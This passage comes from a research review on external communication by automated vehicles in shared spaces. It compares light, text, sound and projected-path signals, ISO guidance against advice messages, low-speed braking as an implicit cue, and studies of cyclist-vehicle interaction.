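- a waving mechanical hand on the roof, with lights on the street and speech from a phone.

Participants preferred having an interface to relying on the vehicle's distance and speed alone. They rated the speaker and street lights most effective and the face with the phone least effective. Each interface combined several signals, so the phone rather than the face may have caused the low rating. But cartoon eyes also rated well below text and sound in Linköping, where no phone was involved. Eyes seem a weak way to show what a vehicle will do, which makes sense because a driver's look does not show it either.

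**Abstract light.** A light strip is visible from further away than a face. Colley and colleagues chose a slowly pulsing cyan band because it is simple, does not depend on language, and signals yielding without appearing to instruct anyone. In their virtual-reality experiment, the band made people feel safer.

Lights did much worse in a parking area, where researchers put a display on the roof of a car and interviewed passers-by who had just encountered it. A steady turquoise bar meant the car was driving itself, a flashing bar meant it was approaching, and a sweeping movement meant it was yielding. According to Rouchitsas and Alm, people could not work out the signals for themselves and trusted them only partly. Most felt safer with a manually driven car, whether or not the display was there.

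Rouchitsas and Alm advise caution about this result because the participants were random passers-by. But passers-by are the right people to ask about a first encounter, and a parking area is more like a shared space than a laboratory is. The setting may explain part of the difference. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) note in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* that eHMIs tend to get clear, positive results in virtual reality, but more mixed ones with physical prototypes and in Wizard of Oz studies, where a hidden driver controls a seemingly driverless car.

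Training can also help pedestrians understand a signal. ISO cites a study by Lagström and Lundgren in which pedestrians interpreted a light strip confidently after a short one-to-one introduction. They first saw the signals without explanation and then saw pictures with the meanings. ISO concludes that people will probably need to encounter any new signal several times to learn it, because no signal seems obvious to most people in every culture.

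**Text and symbols.** Text can be precise, but only people who can read, know the language and are close enough will understand it. In a field experiment that Rouchitsas and Alm describe, pedestrians met a seemingly driverless car at a crosswalk without traffic lights. Cardboard signs on the car showed either "Please go" and a green walking figure, or "Stop" and a red raised hand, while a speaker played the fast or slow sound of a pedestrian crossing. Compared with no interface, people were more confident about crossing with the "Please go" signals and more hesitant with the "Stop" signals.

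The experiment shows that people act on such signals, but not whether the words, the figures or the sounds made the difference. People in Linköping also preferred text, but only as a departure display. Support for displays is weaker when people are asked about them in general. Clamann and colleagues tested signs that showed either the vehicle's speed or whether to walk, and ISO reports that half of their participants said such displays would be helpful on AVs.

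Sound reaches people who are facing away, looking at a phone or unable to see the vehicle, but it also reaches everyone else in the square. ISO therefore advises using sound for infrequent warnings and awareness messages, and light for frequent messages. People in Linköping rated sound well, but participants in the study by Cumbal and colleagues rated it poorly.

These experiments do not produce a single ranking, because each form carried a different message and most were compared with no signal at all. Tran and colleagues faced the same problem with 620 publications and decided against pooling the results statistically because studies used the same label for different measures. They found that researchers agree on simple visual cues that clarify the vehicle's intent, but still disagree about how to implement them and whether they are necessary.

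In a shared space, an abstract light seems suited to signalling that the vehicle is giving way, since it will do so many times an hour. Sound suits the rarer moments when the vehicle is about to set off or is stuck behind someone. Text is more useful for passengers at a stop than for people crossing.

### What people with impaired sight can use

ISO recommended visual signals in 2018, partly because American regulations require electric and hybrid vehicles to make an alert sound at low speed so that pedestrians with impaired sight can hear them coming. ISO reasoned that any other sound would conflict with this alert. However, a light alone leaves out people who cannot see it.

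The concern is fair, but the conclusion disadvantages the people the rule protects. The alert lets a blind pedestrian know that a vehicle is near, but not whether it is giving way, which is what the new light is meant to show. ISO's 2025 document mentions people with disabilities among those designers should consider, but it too covers only visual communication.

Colley and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with impaired sight preferred clear speech to other types of message. Speech can name the vehicle and its action, as in "Car stopped, waiting". The vehicle could speak only when it has stopped and someone is standing close to its path, to avoid constant announcements in a busy square. The volume would have to adjust to the background noise. People who are deaf or hard of hearing, the subject of *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), need the light to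 convey the same message.

Tones are shorter than words but easier to confuse. The cardboard-sign experiment used the sounds of a signal-controlled crossing, which sighted people could check against what they saw. But a blind pedestrian might reasonably conclude that there was a real crossing and that all the traffic had stopped. Vehicles should therefore not use such sounds, even though they are familiar.

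Vibration is another possibility. Colley and Rukzio (2020), in *A Design Space for External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, classify signals partly by modality (visual, auditory or tactile) and partly by location (vehicle, personal device or street). In practice, a tactile message has to come from a device the person carries. A vibrating phone can alert one person without disturbing others, but only if they have it with them and the right software is running. Vibration can therefore supplement speech but should not replace it.

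Partially sighted people may still benefit from the light if it is large, bright and contrasts strongly with the bodywork. A small hand or smile behind a reflective windscreen would be of little use to them.

### The dispute over advice messages

Status and advice messages can have very similar wording. Rouchitsas and Alm describe a display by the company Drive.ai that reads "Waiting for you to cross" and a Lyft design that reads "safe to cross". Drive.ai's status message is true as long as the car keeps waiting, while Lyft's advice is true only if nothing else is coming.

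Colley and Rukzio found in 2020 that most external interface concepts were instructional or advisory. Road users appear to want such messages too, judging by the gestures they expect from drivers and the designs that participants sketched for Cumbal and colleagues.

ISO nevertheless recommends against it. Lee and Domeyer summarise ISO's two documents, ISO/TR 23049:2018 and ISO/PAS 23735:2025, as three conditions for any eHMI:

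- its signals should agree with the vehicle's motion
- it should not give advice to road users
- it should have as few messages as possible, meaning three or fewer.

Both documents are guidance, and neither takes a position on whether AVs need an eHMI. Domeyer's summary is an insider's account, because he works at the Toyota Collaborative Safety Research Center, which had a key role in developing the 2025 document. The center also highlights its own research on how vehicles can communicate through movement, potentially with less hardware.

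#### Why ISO rejects advice

The main reason is that a vehicle cannot guarantee what other traffic will do. ISO points to campaigns in Israel and Sweden that taught drivers not to wave pedestrians across. Drivers there had waved schoolchildren into the road without realising that other cars were speeding through the next lane, and several accidents followed. Rule 195 of the Highway Code, in *Using the road*, also tells British drivers not to wave, flash their lights or use the horn to invite people over a zebra crossing, because another vehicle may be approaching.

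ISO gives two further reasons against advisory designs: people understood them much less consistently in a study by Fridman and colleagues, and vehicles currently show their own state or intention rather than telling others what to do. The second reason is weak on its own because it would count against any new kind of signal. The argument about other traffic is much stronger, especially in shared spaces, where a cyclist can come from almost any direction.

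A status message avoids the problem because it describes something the vehicle controls. ISO notes that an automated system plans its movements, so it can announce them more reliably than a human driver can.

In one of the virtual scenes that Colley and colleagues built, an AV on the near side of a two-lane road stops for a pedestrian while the manually driven cars on the far side keep going. In a variant, a cyclist also cuts across the pedestrian's path. In both versions, the AV could accurately display "I am giving way", but "You can cross" would be false because the cars on the far side are not stopping.

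#### The case for advice

Li and colleagues answer this objection with a concept in which the car shows the waving hand only after its cameras and sensors have confirmed that it and the other person can interact safely. An AV that checks its surroundings before it waves would do better than the drivers who waved at schoolchildren without looking at the next lane.

An AV probably could not track other road users well enough to tell a pedestrian, with a hand signal, that it is safe to cross. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about four seconds to cross a six-metre path, and a cyclist riding at 15 km/h covers about 18 metres in that time. The AV would have to detect everyone within that distance, including people hidden behind a parked van, and predict that none of them would turn towards the pedestrian. It would also have to do this for every other person who might think the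 signal was meant for them. Sensors can reduce the risk, but they cannot guarantee that crossing is safe.

Another argument for advice comes from custom and law. ISO reports that German traffic rules require human-to-human communication when signs and rules are not enough to settle a situation. Li and colleagues' respondents came mainly from Germany, so their preference for gestures may partly reflect what drivers there are supposed to do. Britain discourages waving at crossings, but this can be reconciled with the German rule because a driver can make it clear that they are giving way without declaring the road safe.

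Advice seems unnecessary even in its best case, a deadlock in which each party waits for the other. The vehicle could tell the pedestrian to go, but it could also resolve the deadlock with a status message, either by keeping its "giving way" light on or by announcing that it is about to set off and then moving slowly.

Avoiding advice does not remove the risk. Many people will treat "I am giving way" as permission to cross without looking further, and designers need to test for this over-reliance. Still, checking the far lane is a correct response to a status message, whereas checking it after reading "safe to cross" means doubting the message.

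### Which parts of the concept survive

The concept proposed by Li and colleagues meets ISO's conditions reasonably well, except for its two hand signals. They already accept the condition about motion, since they write that explicit signals may cause distrust if they don't match the vehicle's movement.

| Signal in the concept | Meaning | Result under ISO's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Windscreen light | "I have detected you and am slowing" | Keep as "I am giving way" |
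| Projected brake light | "I am slowing but have not stopped" | Allowed, but largely repeats the windscreen light |
| Warning sign with horn | "Danger" | Keep the horn and drop the sign |
| Waving hand | "You go first" | Drop, because it is advice |
| Thumbs-up | "Thanks" | Drop, because it uses up a message and does not relate to motion |
| Side light bar | "I am turning" | Keep as an extension of the turn signal |

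The limit of three messages rules out the thumbs-up, which gives no advice. A designer who disagreed with the limit could keep a sign of thanks, preferably one that nobody could mistake for "go ahead". The side bar repeats the turn signal, so it adds no message. Its value depends mainly on what cyclists can see from beside the car.

The waving hand is the greatest loss because respondents expected it more than any other signal. The windscreen light, extended to the other sides of the vehicle, can replace it. The light would come on when the car starts to brake for someone and stay on while it waits. Before the car moves again, the light would change and a short sound would follow, providing the missing "I am about to set off" message. If someone were blocking the way, the car would use speech or a quiet sound.

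Habibovic and colleagues tested a light strip at the top of the windscreen. Its middle section was lit when the car was driving itself. The light spread outwards when the car was about to yield and shrank back when it was about to start. ISO reports that people understood all three signals. According to Rouchitsas and Alm, participants who crossed in front of the car in a parking garage felt safer with the strip than without it, but safer still with a human driver.

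That design uses one of its three messages to show the driving mode, which a shared space may not need. ISO notes a debate over whether to display the mode, because doing so makes the vehicle easier to notice but may also encourage people to take advantage of the vehicle. The 2025 document assumes that people will recognise vehicles built without a place for a driver by their appearance. On such a vehicle, a designer could replace the driving-mode message with "I am waiting to pass", provided that lighting rules permit the lamps for the other two messages.

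## Making vehicle movement readable at low speed

Pedestrians on ordinary roads rely more on a vehicle's movement than on drivers' signals. An automated vehicle's movement, or lack of movement, always provides a cue and needs little explanation, whereas sunlight can wash out a lamp and newcomers may not know what the lamp means. In a shared space, though, a vehicle is already moving slowly before it gives way, so people see a much smaller drop in speed.

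### How much slowing people can see

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in time *v*/*a* and distance *v*²/(2*a*). At 2 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 6.9 seconds and 48 metres. At 10 km/h it stops in about 1.4 seconds and 1.9 metres, so someone who glances at a phone for two seconds can miss the whole manoeuvre.

Braking can be easier to see at low speed, because the same deceleration removes a larger share of the car's speed. One second of braking at 2 m/s² removes 72% of a car's speed at 10 km/h but only 14% at 50 km/h. In *A drift-diffusion model to explain vehicle deceleration detection of vulnerable road users*, Trommler, Ackermann and Krems showed 62 people videos of a car approaching at 20 or 40 km/h. The car braked at 1.5 m/s², braked at 3.5 m/s² or did not brake. People detected both levels of braking faster and more accurately at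 20 km/h. But when the car did not brake, people watching it at 20 km/h were more likely to think it was slowing than those watching it at 40 km/h.

Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, found the same mistake in a pedestrian simulator. They asked 30 people whether an approaching driverless car was stopping for them or passing. When the car started six seconds away and held a steady 25 km/h, nearly 90% of answers to the earliest clip were "stopping". When it started three seconds away, the figure was 65%. People judged more accurately in clips that ended with the car closer to them.

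Low speed therefore seems to cause more trouble when a vehicle is going to continue than when it is going to stop. The near misses with shuttles in Trikala fit this pattern. However, neither experiment tested speeds below 20 km/h, and both showed a single car on a road, so the size of the error in a busy square is unknown.

### When to brake and how hard

Tian and colleagues also compared early and late braking. The car stopped 2.5 metres from the pedestrian in both cases, but with late braking it held its speed at first and then braked harder. For example, from 25 km/h and six seconds away, it either braked at 0.62 m/s² throughout or held its speed for 3.4 seconds and then braked at 1.55 m/s². People recognised early braking better, although it was gentler. When the car braked early, those who had not crossed at once were also more likely to set off before it stopped, whereas after late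 braking they tended to wait until it was stationary.

With the car six seconds away, pedestrians set off early in roughly half to three-quarters of trials, and whether it was braking made no significant difference. They seem to have judged the gap rather than waited for the car to brake. *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. The researchers linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator, so that 32 pairs of real people met on a virtual 48 km/h road. They told both people in each pair to imagine being late for a meeting.

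Pedestrians crossed mainly when the driver braked hardest either about 22 metres away, at an average of 2.9 m/s², or about 72 metres away, at an average of only 0.18 m/s². In the second case, the long gap is a more likely reason for crossing than the braking, which removed only about 1% of the car's speed each second, a change that is very hard to see. Yang and colleagues instead interpret this pattern as soft, early braking that encouraged people to cross. When drivers braked softly and late, the car usually went first.

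Early braking can give people more time to act, even if they take longer to notice it. Trommler and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with a car at 20 km/h, people responded faster when it braked harder or later. But the experiments timed responses from the start of braking, so a faster response didn't necessarily leave more time before the car arrived. Suppose people need 1.5 seconds to notice braking that begins five seconds before the car arrives, and one second to notice braking that begins two seconds before. They react faster to the late braking, but have only one second left to act instead of 3.5. Ackermann, Beggiato and colleagues, who ran those experiments, accordingly recommend smooth, early braking in *Deceleration parameters and their applicability as informal communication signal* (2019).

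A slow vehicle can brake early only by braking gently. The table illustrates this for a vehicle that stops 2.5 metres short of a pedestrian's path.

| Speed | Braking rate | Time to stop | Braking distance | Distance from path when braking starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 2.0 m/s² | 6.9 s | 48.2 m | 50.7 m |
| 10 km/h | 2.0 m/s² | 1.4 s | 1.9 m | 4.4 m |
| 10 km/h | 1.0 m/s² | 2.8 s | 3.9 m | 6.4 m |
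| 10 km/h | 0.4 m/s² | 6.9 s | 9.6 m | 12.1 m |

Braking at 0.4 m/s², the slow vehicle gives as long a warning as the fast car and loses the same share of its speed each second. The distance at which it starts braking is realistic for a shuttle. Yielding shuttles began to slow 12 metres from the pedestrian in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026), a virtual-reality study modelled on shopping streets in Delft.

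Such gentle braking adds about 2.8 seconds to each stop compared with braking at 2 m/s², and in a busy square someone is nearly always within 12 metres. *Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (2024) identifies pedestrians repeatedly stopping an AV as an unsolved problem in shared spaces. A braking rate of about 1 m/s² may be a reasonable starting point for tests, because it doubles the warning time and limits how many people the vehicle slows for. The upper limit on the braking rate depends on passenger comfort.

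### Where to stop and whether to creep

In July and August 2026, researchers from the technical universities of Chemnitz and Berlin tested braking with a real shuttle on a Chemnitz campus. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), an announcement on a German science news service, gives their preliminary results. In one study, the researchers varied the shuttle's braking profile and stopping distance, and both substantially influenced how pedestrians experienced the encounter.

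In another study, the shuttle approached at different speeds and appeared to be automated, driven by a person on board or driven remotely. People generally found the encounters safe and comfortable. At higher speeds they felt slightly less safe and comfortable but found the encounter more efficient. The apparent operating mode made no significant difference.

These results are useful because the study used a real vehicle, but the announcement gives no sample sizes. The finding about operating mode could therefore mean that the mode hardly matters or that the study was too small to detect a difference. The preliminary results also show that stopping position matters, but not which position is best.

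Stopping well short probably matters because it leaves people visible room to walk through. At 10 km/h, this adds little delay. If the vehicle stops too far back, however, people may think it has stopped for something else.

Creeping forward uses up that room. At 3 km/h, a vehicle covers four metres in just under five seconds. Creeping can show people at the side that the vehicle is about to leave, but it puts pressure on anyone still in front. The people who most need to move may also not notice it. The wheelchair user and helpers who blocked the car in Sydney would not have seen it edge closer behind them.

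Experimenters can separate the effect of a vehicle creeping forward from the effect of having less time to cross. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019), vehicles moved in expected or unexpected ways but always left pedestrians the same time to cross. If pedestrians still react differently, they are responding to what the movement seems to mean.

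The nose of a braking vehicle also dips. According to Tian and colleagues, earlier studies found that pedestrians understood a vehicle's behavior sooner when it braked early and lightly and its nose dipped strongly. Light braking normally produces only a small dip, so the two are hard to combine. At a deceleration of 0.4 m/s², the dip would be barely visible unless the suspension exaggerated it. The dip is easiest to see from the side, so it is less useful to a person directly in front of the vehicle.

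### Moving sideways

Drivers sometimes shift sideways as they approach a pedestrian. Yang and colleagues found that cars moved an average of 0.24 metres away from pedestrians who did not cross and 0.15 metres away from those who did. They cite a Wizard of Oz study by Fuest and colleagues in which pedestrians recognised an AV's intention to yield sooner when it also shifted sideways.

Yang and colleagues' abstract says that yielding cars moved towards pedestrians, and Lee and Domeyer repeat this, but the averages show only that those cars moved away less. Yang and colleagues suggest that drivers carry over a habit from walking, where the person who goes second steers behind the other.

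A simpler explanation is that drivers leave room for someone they are about to pass. When the pedestrian crossed, the researchers analysed the car's movement only until the pedestrian set off. When the pedestrian did not cross, they also included the car drawing level and passing, which is when a driver would leave the most room. The nine-centimetre difference may therefore come partly from the difference in the periods analysed. In a statistical model that also included braking, sideways movement only just reached significance (*p* = 0.046), while braking was a much stronger predictor.

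An AV should not rely on people noticing a nine-centimetre shift. A larger shift would be easier to see, but it could be ambiguous in a square. A pedestrian might think a vehicle moving away is making room or going first, and moving away from one person may mean moving towards another.

Steering still matters a great deal in shared spaces because many encounters there are not crossings. In Sydney, Wang and colleagues recorded 108 times that pedestrians changed their path for the car. The pedestrians were walking towards the car in 69 of these cases and ahead of it in 32. People in these positions mainly need to know which side the vehicle will pass on. An early, steady change of course can show this, whereas repeated small corrections make it unclear.

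### Brief braking as a signal

An AV could also slow briefly to invite someone to go first, without committing to a stop. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, tested this with 30 people in a driving simulator. Each participant followed a slow car on a rural road and decided whether to overtake it as another car approached from 240 or 280 metres away. The oncoming car either kept its speed or braked for two seconds, at 2.5 or 5 m/s², and then took two seconds to regain its speed.

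Across 3,438 decisions, the researchers found no evidence that the braking changed how often people overtook or how quickly they decided. Participants behaved much the same whether they believed the oncoming car was automated or driven by the experimenter, who pretended to drive at an unconnected simulator.

Mohammad and colleagues suggest that people could not see the braking from so far away, or that the screen did not show it in enough detail. They cite studies in which similar speed changes did influence drivers, at distances of about 50 metres at a narrow passage and 80 metres at a left turn.

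Another possible reason is that people decided before the extra space was noticeable. Overtaking decisions typically take one to three seconds, and after two seconds even the stronger braking had added only ten metres, about 4%, to a gap of at least 240 metres.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that braking fails as a cue at the distances found in a shared space. But a slow vehicle could not copy this manoeuvre, because braking at 2.5 m/s² from 10 km/h would bring it to a stop in 1.1 seconds. Even a smaller dip in speed would be risky near pedestrians, who might think the vehicle was yielding and step out just as it accelerated again.

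### PaveFlow: projecting the path onto the ground

A designer can show a vehicle's movement in advance rather than make it more noticeable. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed PaveFlow, an eHMI that projects the AV's intended path onto the ground in cyan light. The navigation software plans a route around people, and the projector shows the part the vehicle is expected to cover in the next three seconds, which is about 8.3 metres at a steady 10 km/h. As pedestrians move, the software revises the route and the projection changes with it.

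This is a status message because it describes the vehicle's plan. It also gives more detail than a "giving way" light, since people can see whether the path bends around them or crosses their route. Yue and colleagues wanted pedestrians to have the option of letting the vehicle pass, so that it would not always have to give way.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 34, 16 of them women, tested PaveFlow in virtual reality. They walked through a copy of a shared space on the University of Sydney campus while small AVs moved around them at up to 10 km/h. Each person experienced three conditions for about three minutes each: several AVs without the projection, several with it, and one with it. For the experiment, the AVs responded only to their distance from the pedestrian and did not predict where the person would walk.

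The next table gives effect sizes calculated from the published test statistics.

| Measure | Effect of projection with several AVs | *p* | *p* for one AV against several, both with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 1.00 higher | < 0.001 | 0.116 |
| Trust | 0.99 higher | < 0.001 | 0.097 |
| Workload | 0.59 lower | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Practical quality | 0.92 higher | 0.001 | 0.146 |
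| Enjoyment | 0.65 higher | 0.013 | 0.649 |

These are large improvements for safety and trust, and the interviews suggest why. Without the projection, eight people were unsure whether a vehicle would yield. One participant thought a vehicle slowing to a stop had broken down. With several projections, eight people could better tell whether an AV was turning or going straight, but seven struggled to tell when one was slowing or stopping. Six suggested adding a sound for stopping. PaveFlow seems to show direction better than braking, so it is a poor replacement for a "giving way" light.

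Workload was lower with one AV than with several, and Yue and colleagues conclude that PaveFlow becomes less effective as the number of vehicles increases. But one vehicle is easier to deal with than several even without projections, so the study needed a condition with one AV and no projection to support this conclusion. The concern is still reasonable, because nine participants said it was hard to interpret the projections quickly when vehicles changed what they were doing.

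People also disagreed about what the projected path implied. Eight felt that it invaded their space and challenged their right to go first, while six thought that neither side had absolute priority and saw letting the AV pass as a courtesy.

The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether people walked more safely. It compared PaveFlow only with having no eHMI, and a simpler light might have worked as well. Because it was run in virtual reality, it also didn't test the hardest practical problem, making a projection visible in bright daylight or on uneven paving.

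### Movement alone or an added signal

When a pedestrian is watching one vehicle that brakes early, its movement is usually enough to show that it is yielding. In *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* (Lee, 2024), 30 people in a virtual-reality headset could identify a yielding vehicle from its slowing. *How Should an Automated Vehicle Communicate Its Intention to a Pedestrian?*, which also used virtual reality, found that driving behaviour could convey a vehicle's intention and recommends slowing early.

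When people already know that a vehicle will stop, a light mainly adds reassurance, but it can have the opposite effect. Fourteen participants in *From Passersby to Placemaking* said that extra light effects made them feel more secure in this situation. Others found the effects assertive, and one felt that the vehicle wanted them to give way.

Signals are easier to justify when a vehicle moves irregularly. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) compared ways for an AV to show its confidence when encountering a pedestrian. People consistently understood explicit messages, but they had more trouble judging the AV's confidence from its movement when that confidence was low, probably because the vehicle slowed unevenly. Vehicles with explicit messages also slowed more smoothly, which may have influenced how people judged them. Designers should therefore try to smooth the braking before adding a message,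 particularly because any signal has to match the vehicle's motion.

Smoother braking cannot help once the vehicle has stopped. If it sets off at 1 m/s², it covers the first metre in 1.4 seconds, so a person standing that close needs to know before it moves. This is the clearest case for an "about to set off" signal. People who are facing away or cannot see will miss the vehicle's movement, so they need a sound.

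The hardest case is a slow vehicle that will not give way. People tend to assume that it will, and a "giving way" light that stays off does not correct that assumption, because they may not know the vehicle has one. A steady speed accurately indicates that the vehicle will continue, but it is evidently easy to misread from a distance. A projected path could also show this, although some pedestrians would resent it. Until tests show that people understand such a signal in time, the vehicle should be ready to stop for anyone who steps out.

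## Designing for cyclists

A pedestrian who becomes unsure about a vehicle can stop within a step, but a cyclist needs several metres. At 15 km/h, a rider who takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s² travels about 7 metres before stopping. At 18 km/h, the distance is about 9 metres. If riders can't make out a vehicle's signal until they are closer than that, they won't have room to stop.

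Cyclists also have to steer and balance, which takes attention away from the vehicle, and both get harder as they slow down. They normally keep both hands on the handlebar, so waving means losing some steering control and the use of one brake.

Pedestrians mostly need to read a vehicle's front, because they cross ahead of it. Cyclists also ride in front of a vehicle with their backs to it, ride beside it and overtake it. In a shared space, cyclists are often faster than the vehicle. Someone riding at 15 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to pass a five-metre shuttle travelling at 10 km/h, and cannot see a display on its windscreen during that time. If the shuttle turns or moves sideways, the rider may not have room to avoid it.

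A signal for cyclists therefore has to be visible from the side and rear, be readable at a glance, and cover turning and passing as well as yielding. *Keep it Real* (Al-Taie, Abdrabou et al., 2023) cites a simulator study by Hou and colleagues in which cyclists merged into a lane used by AVs. A windscreen display scored poorly for usability because riders had to keep looking over their shoulders. The paper also cites observations of real shuttles, in which cyclists hesitated to pass because they could not tell what the shuttle would do, and some steered into the path of oncoming traffic.

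### Cues between drivers and cyclists in Glasgow

Al-Taie and colleagues, most of them at the University of Glasgow, wanted to base interfaces on how drivers and cyclists already communicate. An observer spent four hours at rush hour at each of five sites with a 30 mph speed limit and recorded 414 driver-cyclist encounters. They counted an encounter as an interaction if the driver or cyclist changed their behaviour to avoid or resolve a conflict over space. The table also includes fuller cue counts from Al-Taie's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Overcoming Critical Interface Design Challenges for Automated Vehicle-Cyclist Interaction*.

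| Site | Encounters | Interactions | Driver's hand gesture | Driver's head turn | Turn signal | Cyclist's hand gesture | Cyclist's head turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with traffic lights | 124 | 31 (25%) | 0 | 13 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Roundabout | 52 | 39 (75%) | 3 | 13 | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Junction without traffic lights | 120 | 81 (68%) | 21 | 2 | 15 | 29 | 31 |
| Cycle lane ending at a give-way line | 24 | 20 (83%) | 4 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
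| Cyclist merging across a lane | 94 | 60 (64%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 45 |
| Total | 414 | 231 (56%) | 28 | 36 | 47 | 77 | 130 |

Traffic lights removed most of the need to interact. At the other four sites, 69% of encounters led to an interaction.

Three-quarters of the drivers' hand gestures came at the junction without traffic lights, where road users also negotiated priority most often. Drivers gestured there in up to 18% of encounters, compared with 12% of the pedestrian encounters in the Leeds car park. This fits the idea that people gesture mainly when their movements have not made clear who goes first. But this is only one junction, and cyclists there had priority over drivers at the give-way lines, so some drivers may have waved only to confirm that priority.

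Drivers used turn signals more often than hand gestures. At every site, the number of turn signals equalled the number of times the observer recorded a driver communicating an intention. Except when negotiating priority, drivers seem to have shown their intentions almost entirely with turn signals. This gives some support to the cyclists who ranked turn signals first in the survey by Li and colleagues, although drivers signal because they are turning, regardless of who is nearby.

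Cyclists showed that they were aware of the driver 97 times, while drivers showed awareness of cyclists only 29 times. A detection light would therefore give riders confirmation they seldom get now. It is less clear whether they need it. No driver gestured or turned towards the cyclist in the 60 merging interactions, and Al-Taie and colleagues suggest that an interface may not be essential for merging.

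The counts have weaknesses. At the junction without traffic lights, the observer recorded 21 driver gestures but only two head turns. Drivers rarely wave at someone without looking, so the observer probably missed many looks or recorded only the gesture when a driver did both. The counts cover only one place, on one day, for each type of site. A second observer checked only one session, though the two agreed closely (kappa 0.86).

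### Where commuting cyclists look

The same team then gave eye-tracking glasses to 12 commuters, who recorded two journeys each. In almost nine hours of video, the researchers found 171 encounters with drivers and counted how often each rider looked at parts of the vehicle and at signs, lights and road markings.

Riders looked at different parts of a vehicle depending on its position. When a driver was parking, 58% of looks went to the side of the vehicle's body, and when a driver overtook, 40% went to the back. In bottlenecks, where a cyclist and a driver approach each other along one narrow lane, riders mostly looked at the front. The bonnet received 35% of looks, and the windscreen and windows 28%. A bottleneck is probably the closest of these situations to a shared space, but the recordings contain only seven bottlenecks.

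At roundabouts, a quarter of cyclists' looks went to road markings, and Al-Taie and colleagues take this as a reason to project signals onto the road. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because riders have reason to look at a give-way line for what it means, but no such reason to search the paving of a shared space.

### Three interfaces tested on a stationary bicycle

From these results and from design sessions with cyclists, Al-Taie developed three eHMIs:

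- Safe Zone projects green light onto the road around the vehicle when it is yielding and red when it is not, and shows a matching traffic sign on the bonnet.
- Emoji-Car has a roof display that shows a cyclist when the vehicle is yielding and a lightning bolt when it is not.
- LightRing is a cyan strip around the vehicle. Its lights move towards the centre of the front bumper when the vehicle is yielding and away from it when it is not. Part of the strip turns dark blue to show that the vehicle has detected the cyclist.

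Twenty people rode a stationary bicycle in virtual reality and met AVs at two kinds of junction, at a roundabout, in a bottleneck and while merging. They had seen videos of the signals beforehand.

| Measure | Safe Zone | Emoji-Car | LightRing | No eHMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the vehicle's intentions (mean, 1–5) | 4.31 | 3.65 | 3.16 | 2.65 |
| Confidence that it had detected them (mean, 1–5) | 4.26 | 4.02 | 3.73 | 2.91 |
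| Perceived safety (median, 1–5) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean cycling speed | 19.1 km/h | 18.8 km/h | 17.5 km/h | 18.3 km/h |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Only LightRing had a separate signal for detection, yet riders were significantly less confident that the vehicle had detected them when it used LightRing than when it used either of the other designs. This supports using a "giving way" light to convey detection as well.

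LightRing probably did worst of the three because its message depends on which way its lights move. A rider has to watch for a moment to see the direction, and some participants said they had no time for that while cycling. They also found Emoji-Car's two symbols hard to tell apart from a distance because both were yellow. Safe Zone avoided these problems, but it combined strong colours, a road projection and familiar signs, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

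In five of the six collisions, the rider was merging in front of a vehicle coming from behind. Six collisions are too few to rank the designs, but they cast some doubt on the suggestion that merging cyclists may not need an interface. Cyclists in real traffic managed without any response from drivers, but they could hear the vehicle behind them and turn round more naturally than someone in a headset.

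People know red and green from traffic lights, so a green glow and a "go" arrow come close to the advice that ISO's guidance rejects. The scores don't measure this drawback. Al-Taie argues that riders can tell the difference from context. One participant reasoned that a red signal on a car is not a rule, and that the car would react if they rode on anyway. This rider did not mistake the signal for an order, but did decide that it was safe to ignore a vehicle that was not going to yield. Red and green are also a poor pair because roughly one man in twelve has trouble telling them apart.

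Al-Taie concludes from ten studies that an interface for cyclists should be visible from anywhere around the vehicle and show only whether the vehicle is yielding. Cyclists from places with mixed traffic were content to rely on the message, while those used to more separation from vehicles wanted to check it against how the vehicle was driving, which is safer.

Displays on the rider or the bicycle can also alert cyclists to a vehicle behind them. The University of Glasgow's *AR tool could give cyclists ‘sixth sense’ and improve self-driving vehicle safety* describes three such prototypes. One shows the vehicle's intentions on the road surface and plays beeps that get louder as the vehicle approaches, another adds a virtual rear-view mirror to augmented-reality glasses, and a third uses a display on the handlebar. Like a vibrating phone, these devices can only supplement the vehicle's own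 signals, and Al-Taie treats wearable ones as optional.

### Noticing that nobody is driving

The Glasgow interfaces are based on the assumption that cyclists miss something when the driver is gone. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether cyclists notice that the driver is absent. In a Wizard of Oz study on a closed part of the Delft university campus, 37 people cycled past the same car eight times. It approached almost head-on at about 10 km/h and stopped 1.5 metres from the cycle path. On half the passes, the driver wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat.

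The researchers told the riders nothing before the first four passes. Afterwards, 11 of the 37 (30%) mentioned in an interview that the driver had sometimes been missing. Another 19 talked about a driver without saying so, and seven never mentioned a driver. For the next four passes, the researchers asked riders to call out whether they saw one. They were right on 127 of 136 passes, or 93%. (Lee and Domeyer give 98%, which does not match the study's own counts.)

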